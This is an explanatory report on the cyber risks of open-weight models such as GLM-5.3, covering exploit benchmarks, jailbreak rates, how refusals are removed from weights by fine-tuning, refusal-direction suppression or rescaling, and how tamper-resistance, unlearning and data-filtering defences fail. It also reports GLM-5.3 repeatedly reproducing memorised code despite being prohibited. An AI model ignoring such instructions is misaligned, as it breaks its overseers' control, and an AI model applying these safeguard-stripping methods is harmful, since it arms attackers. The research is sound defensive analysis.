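*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the main results of Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3, published in September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). A second test had 100 tasks in which the models had to take control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 failed on all of them.

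A difference of six successes in 410 attempts is too small to show whether GLM-5.3 or Mythos Preview is better. If both had the same true success rate and every attempt was independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly half the time. GLM-5.3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2. The results are also consistent with Z.ai's figures, in which GLM-5.3 is far behind Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview.

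Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3's refusals would stop an attacker. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. People can also remove the refusals from GLM-5.3's weights, which Vonk says costs about $1,200. That is more than researchers spent on Llama 2 in 2023, but little for a model with 753 billion parameters.

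Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers and governments consider open-weight models dangerous. OpenAI has a similar interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI stood to benefit from finding that a release was safe.

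The government tests mostly support Anthropic on what GLM-5.3 can do. The Japanese institute found arbitrary code execution in 7 of 41 tasks (17%) with one attempt at each, slightly higher than Anthropic's 12%. CAISI's score of about 61% for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57.2% it had given Mythos Preview, though the two runs may have counted attempts differently. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the two assessments agree. The American government's rivalry with China could bias CAISI's assessment, but Japan's result doesn't depend on it.

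Anthropic's figures on safeguards have weaker outside support. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted most public jailbreaks counts against them, although it concerns the older model and openly malicious requests. Anthropic also chose the techniques it used to compare GLM-5.3 with Claude, and the failure of simple techniques against Claude doesn't show that it would withstand more sophisticated ones. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that GLM-5.3's refusals don't stop it from helping with attacks.

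The security company Irregular tested the unmodified GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In those three, it used access to one application to reach internal services, moved between machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne, but the tests weren't identical.

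### From a benchmark to a real attack

A high score on ExploitBench is evidence that the model can produce working attack code, because the scoring tool runs the code and checks what it does. But the tool runs V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, outside the browser. In Chrome, a *sandbox* limits what a web page can do even after an attacker has taken over V8, so the attacker may still be unable to read the victim's files.

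The flaws in the test are also public, so a model's training data may have included explanations, fixes or even finished exploits. Irregular found a related problem when it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. In a separate test, Irregular prohibited the model from reproducing code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and still reached the correct answers. A model can find a planted flaw much more easily by comparing the program with a memorised copy of the original, but this comparison wouldn't reveal a flaw that was already in the original. Memorised information about public flaws is still useful to attackers because many computer owners haven't installed the latest fixes.

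Simulated networks leave out other obstacles. The one that Kimi K3 attacked has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the goal. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain first. For these reasons, UK AISI and CAISI limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended company systems.

Results also depend on the software around the model, as 360's Tulongfeng system suggested. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well AI systems find a common website flaw that lets a customer see other people's records by changing a number in a request. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, but Semgrep's own system,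 designed for this kind of work, scored 53% to 61%.

Vonk describes an exercise that came closer to a real attack. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The result answers the objections about memorised flaws and about testing V8 alone, but it comes from a single exercise supervised by an expert.

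Critics of the warnings point out that no disaster has happened so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation, mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage, but it is weaker evidence about open-weight models because GPT-5.5 is closed.

The Firefox browser's developers publish code changes before the finished update reaches users, and a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. An attacker would still have to get people to click before the update arrived, and then find a way to profit from the access.

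## Attempts to make safeguards survive release

Developers who want to publish a model's weights and still prevent misuse can try to make its refusals harder to remove. They can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an offender gains little by removing the refusals. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

*Tamper resistance* is how much effort someone with a model's weights needs to undo its safeguards. Researchers often measure it in fine-tuning *steps*, each of which is one update of the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Its 22 authors, who include developers of several of the defences below, accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make this laborious.

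A claim of tamper resistance means little without details of the attack it is meant to withstand. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such a claim to a safe's rating. A safe rated TL-15 should withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

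### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the defence that did best in the comparison of 21 open-weight models. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to prepare the model for them.

The simulated attacker starts from the model's current weights and fine-tunes them on dangerous material until the model predicts that material well. The defender looks for starting weights from which the attacker will do badly. One goal is nested inside the other, because the defender has to run the attack to find out how well the current weights resist it. In simplified notation, the defender chooses the weights *θ* that minimise

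λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_general(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers several kinds of attack. L_safety penalizes what the attacked model can do, and L_general penalizes any loss of ordinary abilities in the model before it is attacked. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two penalties.

In each round, the software attacks a copy of the model for 64 steps and calculates which change to the copy's weights would make it safer. It then discards the copy and applies that change to the original, along with another that protects general abilities. A change calculated for the copy may not suit the original perfectly, but an exact calculation would have to trace every weight's influence through all 64 steps. The main experiments used 750 rounds.

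When the researchers rewarded the defender for increasing the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, which led the attacked model to spread its predictions over many possible next words. With this reward, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the attack.

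Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. The table gives scores on the WMDP questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, where random guessing scores 25%. RMU, in the last column, is an older method that scrambles a model's internal state on dangerous topics.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | RMU, average after attacks |
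|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

Under attack, TAR kept the scores close to guessing, while RMU lost nearly all of its effect. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it protected refusals much less effectively than it suppressed knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

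Qi and colleagues then repeated some of the attacks on TAR's published model, using the original code. They also tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal state towards random noise when it processes harmful requests. In one experiment on RepNoise, they changed only the order of the attacker's training examples, shuffling them differently for each of five runs. At two of the settings tested in the original paper, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

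Rerunning the attacks with different random seeds was enough to defeat TAR too. Results for both defences also changed sharply with different fine-tuning software, slightly different settings or small changes to the wording of the test prompts. An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result, so a good average offers the defender little protection. Qi and colleagues described TAR as claiming resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but a version of the TAR paper that cites their criticism claims only hundreds.

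Tests of BECON, a newer defence, are another example of how a single run can mislead. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares BECON with RepNoise under the same attack, using a harmfulness score on which lower is better. RepNoise did better in the first run, scoring 15.7 to BECON's 27.5. BECON did better in two further runs, scoring 24.6 both times, while RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9.

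Developers of defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues know of no defence that has lasted more than several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attacked it. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and similar defences are meant to make a model resist fine-tuning, but an attacker can use another method. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two known methods that involve no training. One suppresses the direction in the model's internal state that controls refusal, and the other begins the model's reply with compliant text.

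Kuo and colleagues tried these methods on TAR and on SEAM, a defence that trains the model so that weight changes that would improve its harmful answers also make its ordinary answers worse. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers should end up with one that isn't much use. But suppressing the refusal direction involves no fine-tuning, so it doesn't trigger this effect.

The next table shows the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model carried out before and after the researchers suppressed its refusal direction.

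| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the attack's effect across all the defended models as a rise in compliance from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. However, TAR already complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before the attack, which doesn't fit the starting figure. The paper also gives two different results for TAR after the attack, 33% in one table and 77% in another. Another version of the paper, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, gives 97% as the top of the range and concludes that these defences are still shallow.

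For each request, the researchers tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a success if any worked, so these figures apply to a persistent attacker. When they chose one variant in advance, the model protected by SEAM complied with 58% of requests on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. Trying five well-chosen variants raised the HarmBench figure to 90%, so an attacker needed little extra effort.

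TAR held up better than SEAM, but part of its advantage may come from damage to the model. The TAR model scored 47.4% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model and 63.0% for SEAM. A less capable model may produce fewer answers that a judge would call harmful.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which is designed to make models resist this edit, as TAR is designed to make them resist fine-tuning. During training, the software suppresses the refusal direction in a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy gives harmful answers, and adjusts the original to make such answers less likely. In a small Gemma model, ART reduced compliance with harmful requests after the edit from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

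ART can be added to other defences, but the combination is still weak. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with both TAR and ART complied with 43% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 67% after its refusal direction was suppressed. Without any defence, the figures were 76.6% and 99%. An offender who gets a refusal from the combined model can try again or use the other method.

### Why unlearned knowledge returns

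If a model no longer had dangerous knowledge, it wouldn't matter much whether it refused harmful requests. *Unlearning* is an attempt to remove such knowledge from a trained model. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, divides them into those that change the weights and those that instead intervene while the model is running. Only the first kind can protect a published model, since anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the intervention.

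A simple method that changes the weights is to reverse ordinary training. The software adjusts the weights to make a dangerous text less predictable, while continuing to train normally on harmless text:

total loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

Because of the minus sign, the software reduces the total by getting worse at the dangerous text. The number α controls how strongly it preserves its performance on all other text.

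After unlearning, a model does badly on questions about the targeted subject, but the knowledge may still be there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. They used collections of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unconnected events in the twentieth century. They made the model unlearn a whole collection, retrained it on four fifths of the facts, and asked it about the remaining fifth.

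Suppose that before unlearning, the model could correctly give 1948 as the year the World Health Organization was founded. Nobody can work out that year from the dates of a few hundred other events, so if the model gives it correctly after retraining on those events, it was probably still in the weights, and unlearning had only trained the model not to produce it.

Deeb and Roger retrained an unlearned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 628 questions. They then tested it on the remaining fifth of the question set and compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining. For every unlearning method that left the model's other abilities largely intact, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the original's accuracy. The methods included reversed training, RMU and training on wrong answers.

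Unlearning can leave facts stored in a model and add a general habit of answering questions on the subject badly, which takes a much smaller change than erasing the facts. Retraining the model on some of the facts breaks that habit, so the model can recall the others too. Deeb and Roger also found that facts a model had learned in pretraining were easier to recover than facts they had taught it shortly before unlearning. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is.

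Fine-tuning on unrelated text can sometimes remove a safeguard. *Circuit breaking* redirects a model's internal state when it processes dangerous material, so that it can no longer use what it learned in training about that material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) applied this method to dangerous biology and then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of general text unrelated to biological threats. The protection quickly wore off, as ordinary refusals can after harmless fine-tuning.

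### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to tamper with. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and amount of training, but the researchers filtered the data for some of them.

The filter used a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 documents on biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Software flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. A milder version used a small language model as a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase. It kept the harmless ones and removed only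 4.96% of the documents in that phase. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The researchers replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. They found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Standard tests can miss subtler effects, though, and the filter discarded much harmless scientific text.

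O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP. They found that a model could get 46% of them right by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

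The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on WikiText had undone circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

Running ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates its cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. They think finding good training material would be harder for an attacker. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make,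 and a collection of dangerous instructions might require more expertise. Nobody has measured how much this would hinder an attacker.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. The danger is limited because anyone who can find the right paper for the model can also read it, though the model could help an offender who doesn't understand it.

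The researchers added false biology to the training data, hoping to strengthen the filter, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with the vocabulary, which helped them guess.

### The October 2026 critique

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute what these results mean. They argue that what a model knows at release doesn't determine how quickly it can learn, and that the filtered models' apparent resistance may have come from how their weights happened to be scaled. Domenic Rosati, the first author, also led the work on RepNoise.

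The argument depends on the fact that two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. It gives the same output whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 6 and 1, because both pairs multiply to 6. But in training, each weight changes in proportion to the size of the other, so one small update moves the product by an amount proportional to a² + b². That sum is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second, so the second version learns almost three times as fast.

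Large language models contain many such pairs of weights. Anyone with the file can multiply one set by a constant and divide the other by it, which takes very little computing and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Rosati and colleagues did this to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and then fine-tuned them on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, keeping another 100 for testing. They ran each version three times.

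| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Typical number of steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned its training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it look more resistant than the filtered model had, even though its training data had not been filtered. A developer couldn't use rescaling as a safeguard, because an attacker could reverse it just as easily.

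Rosati and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a model's lack of knowledge doesn't guarantee safety. A model could, for example, produce its answer by multiplying its input by a single weight. If that weight is zero, the model always answers zero, so its answers contain no information about the task. But if the correct answer is the input itself, one training step can raise the weight to one and make every answer correct. Similarly, a language model trained without any text about a dangerous virus may have learned enough ordinary biology to learn about the virus quickly.

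The mathematics shows that filtering alone can't guarantee slow recovery, but the experiment on whether it slowed recovery in practice is much weaker evidence. The models were trained for 293 steps on quiz questions, compared with 10,000 steps on long scientific texts in *Deep Ignorance*. Models can memorise answers to the training questions, so new questions are a better test of returning knowledge. On those, rescaling closed more than half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining 6 points could be chance, since there were only three runs and 100 questions.

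The comparison also favours the critics, because they rescaled only the filtered model to make it learn faster. An attacker could rescale the unfiltered model too, and if that also made it learn faster, some of the original gap might reappear.

The paper's introduction calls the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* an artifact of how the model represents its weights. Its discussion more cautiously describes the result as a "limit on standalone certification, not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". The evidence supports the cautious version. *Deep Ignorance* partly answers the critique by identifying the attacker's need for good data as the main obstacle. Rescaling can make a model learn faster from dangerous documents, but the attacker still has to obtain them.

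### Narrow knowledge and broad skills

Filtering training data has worked best on facts that appear in few places and can't be worked out from anything else. For example, the mutations that let a particular virus spread through the air are described in a small number of specialised papers, and a model that has never seen those papers can't deduce the mutations from general biology. A developer can therefore remove the papers without the model losing much other knowledge.

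Filtering does less to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which two other teams removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with harmful requests to recognise and refuse them. Rudeness and obedience also don't depend on rare facts, since a model can be abusive with words it learned from harmless text and can agree to a request without knowing anything about the subject.

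Hacking is difficult to filter for a different reason. A model learns most of the skill from ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to prevent this would have to remove bug reports, security fixes and much of the code. A model that can run programs can also make up for missing documents by learning through practice what makes programs fail. This may be why Moonshot's filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking score so little. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence in computer security as an open question for research on filtering.

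Even within science, the durability of filtering depends on how much a developer removes. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out an entire field can produce durable safeguards, but they cite work by Wei and colleagues (2025) in which filtering a more niche topic did not. This may be a problem for models such as Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model that processes DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left certain viral data out of its training. If the remaining sequences follow many of the same patterns, the model may need only a little fine-tuning to learn the omitted data, much like the model in Rosati's example whose single weight was zero.

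It is also unclear how filtering will work in much larger models. They may learn more from each dangerous document the filter misses, so they may need stricter filters. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite the company's own worst-case study as an example of ineffective filtering. They can't explain why it was ineffective, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. Each fine-tuning step takes more compute in a larger model, which helps the defender, but nobody has established whether a larger model needs more steps or fewer.

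At least one major open-weight developer plans on the assumption that safeguards will fail. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written by Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, accepts that people can strip the safeguards from a published model and pass the altered version on to many others. It adds that for the largest models this risk comes mainly from well-resourced offenders, because altering and running them takes so much computing power and skill. Because a developer can do so little after release, the framework calls for a wider margin of safety, with warning thresholds for dangerous abilities set lower than for closed models. A company could therefore be justified in offering a model through its own interface but not in publishing its weights.

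## How long withholding a capability delays others

A developer that doesn't expect its safeguards to survive release can withhold the weights, but this keeps a capability from offenders only until someone else publishes a model that has it. For hacking, the delay has recently been roughly four to seven months.

### Marginal risk changes with time

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the framework for judging releases by marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk that exists without open-weight models, assesses the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against,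 and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most of it hadn't clearly assessed the added risk. They also expected that risk to change as models and defences improved.

An invented example shows how much the date matters. Suppose 100 offenders a month try to break into company networks, and a developer has a model that would let 50 of them succeed.

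| When the developer releases | Break-ins a month without the release | With the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| A year later, after a rival has published a similar model | 48 | 50 | 2 |
| A year later, if defenders have also fixed many flaws | 28 | 30 | 2 |

Releasing the model in January would add 40 break-ins a month, because only 10 succeed with the best model that offenders can already download. Releasing it a year later would add two a month. If the rival published its model in July, withholding the first model until then prevented 6 × 40 = 240 break-ins, and withholding it longer prevents only two a month.

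Companies are still at risk when the marginal risk is two, because about 50 offenders a month now succeed whatever the developer does. Only the defenders' repairs reduce that number. The value of a delay therefore depends on how long it lasts and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### The lag in hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the *release lag*, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs about as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

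One part of the comparison used 70 short tasks in fields such as website attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight typically required a decade of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI also found it comparable to Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

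The other part was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that British and American testers later gave to Kimi K3. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models even when new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long task going.

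Open-weight models arrive later but are cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both always solved. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for DeepSeek getting less far in each run.

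AISI listed several limits. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different. It also warned that the result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Kimi K3 had only partly caught up with closed models by July. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could complete any of the company's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now has too. But models first succeed well before they succeed reliably. UK AISI and CAISI found that on ExploitBench, the most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution in an average of 20 of the 41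 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, above GPT-5.4 (157), from March, and just below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. They put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, although CAISI's parent agency had put it only about four months behind. Some of this difference arises because Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, when the leading closed models had already reached 171. Only about six months passed between the releases of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.3, so their figure isn't evidence that the lag has grown since AISI's study. They also caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

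### The lag in general ability

While the lag in hacking was shrinking, the lag in general ability grew slightly. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of three months behind closed ones between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. This method favors the open-weight model, which counts as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of comparisons on repeatedly resampled test results. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

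Even six months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, which draws on 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

Companies also keep some of their best models private, so outsiders can compare only the released ones. The American lead could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos warns that China may have very good models that nobody outside has seen.

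All these figures apply to an offender who can run the largest open-weight models. Someone with only a home computer usually has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the leading models within a year.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can learn from a stronger model without having its weights. In *distillation*, the developer sends the stronger model many requests, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. For a programming problem, an answer might show how the stronger model found an error and corrected it. This gives the developer worked solutions that its own model might have needed a lot of trial and error to find.

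Several people have accused Chinese companies of distilling closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of illegally distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to the claim. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and argues that Kimi K3's weak results on exploits support it. One possible explanation for those results is that closed models' safeguards block many requests for exploits, so a rival could copy their general programming ability more easily than their hacking ability.

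*GLM-5.3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at this work, having released its first GLM model in 2021. Z.ai also built its own exercises for GLM-5.3, and the model came close to Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on sale. This doesn't rule out distillation, because OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-5.5, which is nearly equal to Mythos Preview, since April. If distillation did help, a closed developer can shorten the lag just by selling access to its model.

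### Restricting Mythos Preview and postponing GLM-5.3

Anthropic and Z.ai both held back a model because of its hacking ability, but in very different ways. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, kept it off the market and launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it for defence. Fasano and colleagues credit these organisations with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, so the head start lasted less than five months.

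How much of that head start Anthropic created depends on what it would otherwise have done. Publishing the weights in April would have given offenders such a model almost five months sooner. But Anthropic sells closed models, so the more realistic alternative was to sell this one with safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. Offenders would then have gained only the help they could get by bypassing the safeguards, although rivals could also have started collecting the model's answers. Finding the 10,000 vulnerabilities is a clearer achievement, but it protects people only after someone fixes the flaws and they install the fixes.

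Z.ai's delay was much shorter. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that selected partners got access first, and that Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. The company had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

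Z.ai can apply the screening, monitoring and verification on its own service, but not to copies that other people run. Axios reported that the company acknowledged this on the day of the announcement. The refusals come with the weights, but simple techniques usually got past them in Anthropic's tests. Two weeks of work on safeguards therefore did little to stop offenders who downloaded the model. The launch partners got to use the model briefly before everyone else, and other defenders got two weeks' warning.

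The delay may matter more as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying a release of weights. Concordia wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, so it has a stake in presenting Z.ai as responsible.

The two delays also differ in how they end. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary measure with the policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploits. Those companies can admit more or fewer users as they learn what happens, but Z.ai lost that choice when it published the weights.

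### Whether someone else will release it anyway

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by making public and private networks more secure. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, writes that stopping the spread of such models would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

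They may well be right about the long run, but that doesn't mean one company's release makes no difference. Suppose three developers finish equally capable open-weight models in March, May and November. If the first withholds its model, offenders wait two more months. If the second does too, they wait eight months, and if all three do, they wait until a fourth developer catches up. The second developer's restraint delays offenders by six months if the first has also held back, but has no effect if the first has already published. Once one model is out, each of the other developers can truthfully say that its own release changes little, yet the three together decide when offenders get the ability.

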